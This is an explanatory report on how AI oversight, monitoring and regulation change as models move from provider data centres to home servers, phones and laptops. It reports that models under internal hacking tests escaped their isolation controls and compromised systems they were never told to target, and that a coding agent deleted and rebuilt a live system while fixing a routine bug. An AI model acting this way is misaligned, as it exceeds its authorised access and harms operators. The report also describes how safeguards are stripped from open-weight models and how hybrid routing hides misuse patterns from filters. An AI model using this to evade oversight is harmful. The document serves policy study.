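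OpenAI has since built a much faster way to stop its models. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs, including training and evaluation, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system itself fails, the models' output stops too. The system doesn't cover customers' conversations, for which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate protections.

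The 35 seconds start only after a person or an automated system decides to stop the job. OpenAI took two days to reach that decision with the GPT-4o update. Even 35 seconds can matter with an agent, because a model that writes 50 tokens a second can produce 1,750 tokens in that time, enough for dozens of short commands.

### Which powers survive in each arrangement

The table shows what the company that supplies the model or the service can still do. Shared data centres and user-owned devices have two rows each because this depends on who controls the model.

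| Arrangement | Know who is asking | Filter prompts and answers | Spot patterns across users | Replace a faulty version | Stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data centre, provider's own model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared data centre, open-weight model run by a tenant | The cloud company knows who pays | Only the tenant can | Only the tenant can | Only the tenant can | The cloud company can close the account |
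| Hosted home server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, when the server is online | Yes, with a safeguard for servers that lose contact |
| User-owned phone, phone maker's closed model | It may know the owner, but not the questions | Yes, with software on the phone | No | Through a software update | Through a software update |
| User-owned computer, open-weight model | No | Only if the owner keeps the filter on | No | Only if the owner installs the new version | No |
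| Devices pooled through a marketplace | The marketplace can | The marketplace can, for jobs it distributes | The marketplace can, for jobs it distributes | The marketplace can, for jobs it distributes | The marketplace can stop sending jobs, but owners keep their copies |
| Hybrid routing | For remote requests | For remote requests | For remote requests | For the remote model | For the remote model |

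People who pool their own machines at home are in the same position as the owner of a single computer with an open-weight model.

#### Hosted home servers

Supervising a server in someone's garden is much like supervising one in a data centre, except that the operator needs a plan for servers that lose contact. The operator could let each server run for five minutes at a time and require it to request a renewal to keep running. A disconnected server would then stop within five minutes, unless someone had broken into it and removed the check. The disadvantage is that if the operator's control system failed for longer than five minutes, every healthy server would stop too. OpenAI accepted a similar disadvantage in the design of Control Room.

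#### Closed models on phones

A company can correct a model on devices it doesn't own, as Apple did with its notification summaries, which condense alerts from apps. In December 2024 the BBC complained that the feature had attributed a false headline to BBC News. About six weeks later, in late January 2025, Apple released a software update that switched off the summaries for news apps.

Much of that delay probably came from Apple's decisions and release schedule. But the update helped only people who installed it. The phones produced the summaries locally, so Apple also couldn't search them for similar mistakes and had to rely on complaints and its own tests.

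A company can also give up some of its control over a model that runs in a data centre. Apple's Private Cloud Compute doesn't keep conversations, so Apple can't search them for misuse, but Apple can still replace the software and stop the servers.

#### Hybrid routing

Hybrid routing can hide most of a person's questions from the provider of the large model. The provider would see fewer than one question in five with the perfect router that Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated, and just over a third with a router that was right 80 percent of the time.

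The provider would see the hardest questions, which may include many of the most dangerous ones, but it would have more trouble spotting patterns of misuse. A user with 20 suspicious requests might set off the filter many times by sending them all to a data centre, but might look like an ordinary user after sending only four and running the rest on a local device.

### After the weights are public

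Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o rollback with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If someone found the same kind of sycophancy in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but couldn't withdraw the old one. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix for an open-weight model works only if users choose to install it. Many might not, just as many owners of open Ollama servers don't keep Ollama up to date.

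Anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, and people who retrain a model sometimes weaken them by accident. The long supply chains of open-weight models also make it hard to establish who is responsible for any harm. If a popular model has a fault, all the products built on it may have the same fault.

Developers of open-weight models know very little about how people use them. Download counts are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may download the same file every day, while a company may download it once and serve thousands of customers. Without better data, researchers can't tell what share of use is harmful, or whether the benefits of a release outweigh its risks.

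#### Safeguards for open-weight models

Casper and colleagues divide possible safeguards into five groups. They also checked which safeguards were mentioned in the technical reports for ten developers' most downloaded model families from 2025.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Main weakness so far | Developers that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | To keep the model from learning dangerous material | The model can still use such material if someone supplies it with a question | 6 of 10 |
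| Tamper-resistant training | To make safeguards harder to remove | Determined outside testers have defeated it | None |
| Tampering tests | To find out before release what a modified version could do | Researchers have no standard method | 1 of 10 |
| Staged release | To find faults while the developer can still withdraw the model | It doesn't help with faults that appear after the weights are public | None |
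| Tracing | To identify a model and the changes people have made to it | Ordinary changes, such as quantisation, can erase the identifying marks | None |

A developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it, so these numbers cover only the safeguards that developers report. Some of the six reports that mention data filtering give it only a sentence or two.

Data filtering looks like the most promising of the five. In one experiment described by Casper and colleagues, filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole scientific field, such as a branch of biology that could help someone make a weapon. It works less well for general tendencies such as rudeness. The results also depend on how developers filter the data, since filtering had little effect in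 a test on gpt-oss.

Filtering is harder to apply to computer security because much of the knowledge that helps attackers also helps defenders. A model without that knowledge would be less useful to someone trying to prevent attacks.

OpenAI was the only developer of the ten to report tampering tests. Before it released gpt-oss, its researchers made harmful versions of the model to estimate the worst that others could do with it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers judge any open-weight model this way, by what a skilled and well-funded outsider could turn it into. A developer should therefore apply a stricter limit to an open-weight model than to an equally capable one kept on its own servers. The recommendation is notable because some of the group work for Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself.

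#### Releasing a model in stages

Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners tested it first in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered it more widely as an online service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

A fault like GPT-4o's would probably have shown up during the online stage, since two days of ordinary use were enough to reveal it. A rarer fault or a backdoor could easily go undetected at that stage.

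A developer could also keep part of a model permanently on its own server and stop the model by withdrawing that part. The model would run slowly, because every token would require sending data over the internet. Casper and colleagues add that outsiders may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small, and nobody knows how large it would have to be to prevent this. They treat the approach as a step before full release, because people who depend on a company's server can't run the whole model themselves.

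### How well does central oversight work?

Central oversight sometimes catches serious misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, were using its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. It spent ten days investigating, closing accounts and warning the targets. The hackers had already succeeded in a few cases, so Anthropic probably reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. If the hackers had used an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would have had no accounts to close and perhaps no way of finding out about the attacks.

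Other attackers get past providers' checks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a sharp increase in AI-driven attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the increase largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to commercial models. A provider may then see many buyers' requests under one account, which makes it hard to tell which buyer sent which request.

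The NCSC's statement, as Martin reports it, suggests that restricting only open models or only resold access would leave attackers with the other. It doesn't show which contributed more to the attacks. A provider that finds a resold account can close it, but can't do the same to a copy of an open model that attackers run themselves.

The attackers exploited only known kinds of weakness. An organisation that installs updates and controls access to its systems therefore has some protection, whichever model an attacker uses.

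The evidence of harm from open weights is stronger for images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. A provider could filter such requests on its own servers and report the people who make them, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

Central control can also fail inside the company that has it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident in 2026, when the company was testing its models' hacking abilities internally. The models, which had reduced safeguards for the tests, got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

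A bad update can also reach every customer of a central service within a day or two, as the GPT-4o update did. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home keeps the same version until they choose to change it. A small business that has tested a model on its own invoices may reasonably prefer this.

#### Four months of protection

The value of monitoring closed models also depends on how soon open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI estimated the lag in May 2026 at about four months. So even if a provider monitors a dangerous new ability perfectly, an open-weight model may have the same ability, without monitoring, about four months later.

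This is only a rough guide, because the lag in a particular ability may differ from the lag in average scores. Tse and colleagues also expect the risk from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-funded groups, since these models are expensive to run and retrain. Models that fit on a home computer lag further behind.

Monitoring is useful even if it only delays attackers from gaining an ability, because defenders can use that time to fix weaknesses in their systems.

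### Surveillance, dependence and outside inspection

A provider has to process conversations in readable form to look for misuse, and it usually has to store them and link them to an account to find patterns. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and arguments with their partners. Even in the invented example above, with a very accurate filter and a second check, about 1,000 harmless conversations a day would reach human reviewers. A provider can limit this exposure by deleting records quickly, but then it can't recognise a pattern that develops over several months.

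Some people may avoid asking legitimate questions if they think someone will read them. A journalist investigating weapons smuggling, or a teenager with questions about sex, has good reason to want a private conversation. A local model offers that privacy, but it offers the same privacy to someone planning a crime.

The ability to withdraw a model, which OpenAI used in April 2025 to correct a dangerous fault, also gives a company power over people who depend on the model. In August OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days after many of them complained.

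Companies can also use this power against competitors. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access that Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, had to its Claude models. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy Windsurf at the time, and Anthropic had an obvious reason not to supply its main rival. But Windsurf's customers lost a service they relied on.

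With an open-weight model, a business can move to another host or run the model itself. This matters most where only a few companies offer good enough models. It also matters to governments that don't want a foreign company to be able to switch off their public services.

Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model's internal calculations, alter parts of them and repeat another team's experiment on exactly the same version. With ordinary access to a closed model, they can only send prompts and read the answers. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

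A provider can give auditors similar access to a closed model, but it chooses the auditors and may limit what they publish. Open release lets anyone inspect the model, including people the developer would never have invited. They can publish a fault as soon as they find it, but nobody can correct every copy.

How to balance these interests depends on what the model can do. A model that helps people write letters gives criminals little they didn't already have, so there is a strong case for privacy and open inspection. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, being unable to withdraw it would matter far more. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones. They expect some models to be too dangerous to release openly, and others to do more harm if a single company controls them.

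### What can replace a provider's monitoring

#### Controls on the device

An owner can run a filter alongside a local model. Alibaba publishes a family of small models for this purpose, called Qwen3Guard. The smallest has 0.6 billion parameters and would take up about 0.3 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits easily on a laptop. A filter like this can help protect a child or catch accidents, but it cannot stop an owner who wants to cause harm, because the owner can switch it off.

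An employer has more control because it can manage its staff's laptops remotely. It can decide which models the laptops may run, install updates and collect records of what agents do. The employer, rather than the model's developer, then provides central oversight of computing that happens locally.

Limits on an agent's actions may be more useful than filters on its text. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in December 2025 in which an Amazon Web Services coding agent, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt the whole live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A filter for harmful language might not have blocked any of the agent's commands, but requiring a person to approve every deletion could have stopped it, whether the model ran in a data centre or on a laptop.

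Approval becomes a weaker safeguard as people find an agent useful, because they check its work less carefully. This problem came up in several parts of Bollinger and colleagues' research. For example, someone who has approved a hundred sensible requests may not read the next one.

#### Rules on the websites that share models

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope. These sites can refuse to host a harmful model, ask people to identify themselves before downloading a risky one, or display warnings. Tse and colleagues regard these sites and the businesses that run open-weight models as the main points of control left after a model is released.

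Sites that host models have trouble enforcing their rules. People may upload thousands of models a day, and testing each one thoroughly takes a lot of computing power. When someone alters a model and uploads the new version, it doesn't always keep the original's restrictions on use.

Better tracing might help a site find every altered version of a banned model. But with current methods, mapping how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of pairwise comparisons, and models made by merging several others are especially hard to trace.

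#### Checks by websites and banks

Many harmful actions involve another organisation that can refuse to cooperate. A bank can delay an unusual payment, a website can limit how many accounts one person opens, and a company that makes DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus. These checks work the same way whether the customer used a closed model, an open one or no AI at all.

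An organisation such as a bank or laboratory sees only its own part of what happens. If a home agent pays a false invoice using its owner's login, the payment looks to the bank as if the owner made it. Asking the owner to confirm the payment with a code sent to their phone would help, unless the agent can also read the phone's messages and enter the code. If a model writes a convincing lie for someone to post, no bank or laboratory is involved.

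Website operators may try to recognise agents by how fast they act or at what hours they are active. Bollinger and colleagues rate continuous activity at an inhuman pace as a weak sign, because an agent can easily imitate human timing. The experts they interviewed had more confidence in signs such as an agent doing far more than its task requires, but a website's operator often doesn't know what the task was.

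#### Looking for trouble from outside

Bollinger and colleagues also considered how independent investigators could find AI systems that have escaped human control. They interviewed 14 experts and identified 12 kinds of evidence, including conversations that users publish, reports in incident databases and traffic to the companies that host models. One project has already used published conversations to document hundreds of incidents of concerning behaviour, but it can find only behaviour that users noticed and chose to share.

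They conclude that outsiders can see less of what agents do as agents move from the cloud to hybrid systems and then to fully local ones. They consider watching traffic to model hosts the most reliable method, because they expect the most capable agents to depend on a few cloud companies. An agent that runs a good open-weight model on its owner's desktop wouldn't produce that traffic. Outsiders could detect it only through its effects elsewhere, such as the emails it sent or the websites it visited.

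Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But open release makes such an incident harder to notice, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that none have happened.

#### Little evidence so far

Bollinger and colleagues call their methods exploratory because nobody has tested them against a confirmed case of an AI system escaping human control. There also seem to be no published measurements of how often device controls, hosting rules or checks by banks and websites stop a harmful agent running locally.

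Researchers could test some of these checks fairly easily. They could give an agent a mix of ordinary errands and simulated frauds, run it on a copy of a bank's website with and without each check, and count how many frauds succeed. They would also have to count the legitimate payments each check blocks, because owners will switch off or work around a check that often gets in their way.

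## What laws and regulators can reach

Banks, websites and model providers choose many of their own safety checks, but a law can make such checks compulsory. Lawmakers can put duties on the company that trains a model, the company that runs it, the people who use it or the companies that make the chips. When computing moves out of data centres, some of these companies and people become much harder to find, but others do not.

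### Why regulators start with large sites

Governments often regulate AI through computing power, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons. Large-scale computing is detectable because it needs buildings and a lot of electricity. Governments can limit access to it by restricting sales of advanced chips, which only a few companies make. They can also measure it by counting chips and arithmetic operations, which is easier than measuring a model's abilities. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) adds that only a few rich companies can afford the largest projects, so rules aimed at them spare users and small firms the paperwork.

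Cloud companies already hold much of the information a regulator would want. To bill customers, they have to record which chips each one rents and for how long. Ansari cites tests in which software recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power draw and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested how accurate such software is when a customer tries to disguise the training. Electricity use alone is weaker evidence, because a climate simulation can draw as much power as an AI model.

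Rules written for large sites can miss a large fleet of small servers. An American executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that computing threshold takes roughly 100,000 H100-class chips. SPAN plans to install 8,000 home servers with 128,000 GPUs in total, but home internet connections are far slower than 100 gigabits per second, so the fleet would not have counted as a cluster. A regulator could still find it easily, because one company owns every server and keeps records of its customers.

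Open-weight models can also have operators that are easy to find. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on a service provider's machines in the United States, where one assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Alibaba does not automatically see those conversations, but American officials can question Airbnb, as two congressional committees did. The hardest case for a regulator is a person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, because no company operates the model.

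### Laws that follow the developer

Some laws put duties on a model's developer that apply wherever the model later runs. The three main examples are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| Law | Main trigger | Open weights | People who modify a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Exempt from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk | Under the European Commission's guidelines, they take on a developer's duties if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation |
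| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue | No exemption | Further training counts towards the threshold, but few modifiers have enough revenue for the fullest duties |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No exemption | Much the same as in California |

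The European exemption is fairly narrow. A developer that publishes weights under a free licence doesn't have to prepare the usual technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, as it would for a closed model.

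*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act covers developers that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. In June 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as some uses in education, until December 2027 or August 2028. Those duties are separate from the ones for general-purpose models.

California's law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts as deploying the model. A large developer therefore has to publish its safety framework and a report on the new model whether it releases the weights or keeps them on its own servers.

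The European rule for those who modify AI models applies to almost nobody who removes a model's safeguards. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, someone who modifies it takes on a developer's duties only after using more than 10²⁵ operations. According to a congressional report from November 2026, stripping the safeguards from a leading open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour and 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, $3,000 buys about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one seven-thousandth of the threshold. A limit based on computation makes sense for finding new, more capable models, but not for finding changes that make an existing model more dangerous.

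The Act also exempts purely personal use of AI, such as running a model at home to write letters, from the duties it places on users. Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses a model to commit fraud or break into a computer.

The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the model is open-weight, the developer can take down its download page and ask other websites to do the same, but this won't affect copies people already have.

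#### Somebody has to notice the incident

Developers can report only the safety incidents they know about. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets limits of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm.

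If someone uses an open-weight model on their own desktop to attack a hospital, the developer will probably hear about it from the police or the news, and perhaps nobody will ever establish which model the attacker used. One kind of incident in California's law, unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, hardly applies to open-weight models because anyone may download and alter their weights.

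California partly addresses this problem by letting members of the public report incidents too. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests drug safety as a model for AI. Medicines regulators collect reports of side effects themselves, so they don't depend entirely on the manufacturer. The paper also recommends two features of aviation safety: investigators who are independent of both the airlines and the regulator, and a system in which reporting an accident doesn't mean accepting liability for it. A public register of AI incidents would work for local models too, if victims or investigators could tell that an AI model was involved.

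#### What a training threshold can detect

A fixed threshold covers less over time, because developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. Ansari estimates that the computation needed falls by roughly a factor of three a year on the most demanding benchmarks. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, less than half the European threshold. The Commission can update its threshold. It can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but it first has to know that the model deserves attention.

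Splitting training across several sites does not change the legal duties, since the thresholds count all the operations that go into a model, wherever they happen. But it can make training harder to detect, because each site may look ordinary in size and each cloud company has records of only its own part. According to Ansari's hardware paper, software for recognising training becomes less accurate when several providers share the work, and the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to check the totals that developers report. Thresholds therefore depend heavily on honest reporting, and the size of a data centre is only supporting evidence.

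### Regulating models while they run

Thresholds apply to training, but much of what a model can do depends on how people run it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari) groups 20 measures for regulating inference by three functions and rates how ready each one is. Measures rated "near-term" are about two to three years away, and those rated "requires R&D" are about five to ten years away.

| Function | Currently deployable | Not yet deployable |
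|---|---|---|
| Monitoring: recording what happens | Counting the tokens in each request; counting hidden reasoning and reused text; recording which region served a request; identifying the customer | Classifying work by which experts a model activates (near-term); metering electricity per request (speculative) |
| Verification: checking that the records are true | Signing an agent's tool calls; reporting test results; recording which documents a model consulted; showing its reasoning | Proving which software ran (near-term); mathematical proof of a calculation, and a hardware certificate for each answer (both require R&D) |
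| Enforcement: limiting what a model can do | Licensing customers; filtering answers; restricting where a model runs; limiting the number of requests; limiting an agent's actions; isolating its tools; switching the model off | None |

Fifteen of the 20 count as currently deployable, meaning that at least one large provider already uses the basic technology, but a regulator may not be able to rely on them. For example, providers can report how a model did on a safety test, but none of the providers in the study signs the results or has them independently confirmed as part of this service.

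The ratings also involve some judgement. A second person rated seven of the measures, agreeing with Ansari on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously. The "speculative" rating for metering electricity seems too low by the paper's own scale. Ansari acknowledges that data centres already have the necessary meters and that providers don't offer the figures to customers. Google has published an average for one of its services, though not a reading for each request.

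The readiness ratings don't show which users a measure would stop. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 measures as adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. If a state runs the model on its own machines, none are adequate and 17 are inadequate. Someone running a model on a laptop has far fewer resources than a state, but also has no provider that could count tokens, check an identity or filter an answer. Enforcement measures have the best readiness ratings, but most of them need a provider's cooperation.

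This matters particularly for countries that have few large data centres and train no leading models. Ansari points out that these countries can mostly influence only how companies offer AI services to their residents. If those residents switch to models on their own computers, the countries lose much of that influence, but they also depend less on foreign companies.

#### Measures built into chips

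Chips could in principle enforce rules on machines that no provider watches. Ansari's hardware paper rates 20 measures of this kind, some of which work through cloud companies. It rates the use of cloud billing records as deployable now. Identity checks for large customers are near-term rather than immediate, mainly because cloud companies would have to coordinate. A meter inside the chip that counts its operations still needs R&D.

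One proposed design puts up to 10,000 small security circuits on each chip. Each licence allows the chip a set amount of computing, and the owner needs a new one when it runs out. Each circuit would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all of them together would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Stopping someone who has the chip from tampering with it would be harder than finding room for the circuits.

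Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip makers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such meters, and that enough of the new chips would come into use after another 4 years. If work had begun in April 2026, the meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. The plan also depends on only a few manufacturers still making advanced chips by then, and Ansari thinks this may remain true for only about that long.

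### From data-centre chips to phones and laptops

Measures designed for data centres would have to work on hundreds of millions of phones and computers to cover local AI. Some could do so much more easily than others:

| Measure | Could it cover consumer devices? | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before release | Yes, because it applies to the model rather than the device | None for users |
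| Updating or switching off a phone maker's own model | Yes, through ordinary software updates | Little |
| Checking identity before a download | Yes, on large websites, but not for copies that people pass on | A record of who has which model |
| Proving which model a device is running | Fairly easily on phones that accept only approved software, much less easily on PCs | A record of the software people use |
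| Counting a chip's operations | Only on new chips, after years of development | A record of when people use their devices and how heavily |
| Monitoring household electricity | Many homes have suitable meters, but the readings don't identify AI | Information about people's daily routines |
| Searching prompts on the device and reporting matches | Technically yes, if the owner can't switch it off | Very high, because software searches private writing |

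Counting operations would reveal little about AI on a home computer. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 2.6 × 10¹³ operations for a 400-token answer. A graphics card running a game at 50 trillion operations a second would do as much arithmetic in an hour as about 7,000 such answers require. A limit low enough to restrict AI would also stop people from playing games.

Recognising AI work from other signs would produce too many mistakes. If software that was 95 percent accurate checked 300 million devices that weren't running AI, it could wrongly flag 15 million of them. Even a correct flag would show only that someone was running a model, which is legal and usually harmless. In a data centre, the same software might flag a few hundred customers, and the cloud company could ask each one what they were doing.

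Laws also treat private messages differently from business records. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications rather than to financial reporting, and notes that it's unclear how much monitoring existing privacy laws would allow. Monitoring a local model would be even more intrusive, because the device would have to report on prompts that nobody else would otherwise see.

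For ordinary home computers, testing models before release and setting rules for large download sites therefore seem more sensible than monitoring each device. Neither does anything about a dangerous model that is already in circulation. Controlling such a model through the devices themselves would mean restricting what hundreds of millions of people can run, and a determined person could still keep an older, unrestricted computer.

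### Does heavy computing make open weights less important?

How much that gap matters depends partly on how much computing a dangerous model needs. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considered what would happen if AI improved mainly by computing for longer on each answer, while training runs stopped growing much. Ord suggests a rough rule for combining the two, counted in powers of ten:

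equivalent training = actual training + 0.7 × extra computing per answer

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might use 10,000 times as much computing as usual for each answer. By this rule, it would perform like a model trained with about 10²⁶·⁸ operations (the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4), even though its training was well below every legal threshold.

If running a model takes a lot of computing, free weights are worth less, because whoever downloads them still has to pay to run them. Ord concludes that open-weight models would become less useful to ordinary users and less dangerous in the wrong hands, and that thieves would gain less from stealing a closed model's weights. Those with many chips would matter more. By the same reasoning, if small models can do the work with little computing, open weights matter more and large operators less.

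Ord also expects operators to spread inference over many sites, which would make it harder for regulators to keep track of AI by watching the largest data centres. There might be more room for smaller companies, because each additional customer would cost more to serve.

#### Evidence from 2026

Some evidence supports Ord. Reasoning and agents have greatly increased the computing that many tasks need, and the largest open-weight models don't fit on ordinary home computers. People who want to run the strongest open-weight models therefore mostly have to rent machines from a company that knows who is paying.

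But small models also improved quickly without thousands of times more computing, and the best local ones now handle most single questions. For everyday questions, the second half of the argument therefore fits better, and open weights have become more important.

The strongest evidence against Ord's conclusion comes from computer security. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) describe a test of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.AI. In September 2026, an American AI developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, a model whose developer had considered it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees also cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions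 used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

The American developer competes with Zhipu, which calls for some caution, but the US government's standards institute also called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in this field. The gap may have narrowed less than that suggests, since five months is close to six. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to Congress, cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

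Ord's argument works better for heavy use than for rare, valuable tasks. Suppose an agent needs 10 million tokens to find one serious software flaw. By the earlier estimates, a server with eight H100s could produce them in a little over an hour by working on many attempts at once, or in about 12 hours by handling one request at a time. At $3 per chip-hour, this would cost about $26 to $280. The token count and price are illustrative, but even a cost 100 times higher would not deter a well-funded criminal group. That cost would be far too high for a company that wanted to give every customer the same amount of computing.

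The cost of computing can therefore limit how many people use a powerful open-weight model and how often, but it may not prevent serious misuse by a few. It also gives regulators a reason to watch companies that rent out large machines, because even someone who gets the weights for free may need such a machine to run them.

### The House chairs' proposals on Chinese models

Many of the best open-weight models come from China, so American lawmakers have begun to treat them as a national security issue. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two congressional committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of an investigation into how American companies use these models. The chairs compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace that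 equipment.

The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, lists the main ones:

- build an American open-weight alternative
- set a standard for recording where models come from
- create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
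- test Chinese models systematically

The bill of materials addresses the difficulty of identifying a model inside a product. A model is harder to find than a Huawei radio on a tower because a company can download it, alter it, rename it and build it into another product. The list will be accurate only if each supplier knows what it bought and passes that information on. A government inspector couldn't easily check the list, since researchers still have trouble tracing altered models.

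A ban on Chinese models in federal contracts is easier to enforce than a general ban, because the government knows its contractors and can stop paying them. But a contractor could still run a Chinese model for its other customers, and anyone could still download one.

The comparison with Huawei also has limits, because an open-weight model on an American server doesn't automatically send data to its developer, and the developer can't switch it off. The remaining risks are hidden behaviour in the weights and dependence on future versions. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China say that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. An American company could usually keep running the version it already had, but it might fall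 behind competitors with newer ones.

#### The case for openness

The report seems to have drawn no detailed public reply by early December, but supporters of open models had answered similar proposals earlier in the year. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that excellent open-source models "should be used". Nvidia benefits when more organisations run their own models, since many of them need its chips, but people without that interest make a similar case. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, argue that open models let defenders search for weaknesses on their own machines and help people adapt AI to languages that large companies neglect.

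A broad ban also faces legal and practical objections. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that banning models freely available online could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security says the government may worry about harming start-ups that rely on Chinese models and weakening support for open-source AI. Both prefer rules for government suppliers and published findings about security risks, which overlap with what the House chairs later proposed.

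In a July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026), the chairs acknowledge that open-weight models can cost less, allow more customisation and reduce reliance on a few closed providers. Their plan for an American alternative would keep those advantages, but it would also keep the problems of open release, which are the same whether the developer is American or Chinese.

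Trump administration officials have discussed a milder measure, which would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It wasn't clear in November whether the idea had much support. Such a rule would cover companies that deal with the public and have a reputation to protect, but it would do little about a model on a private laptop, whose owner has no customers to inform.
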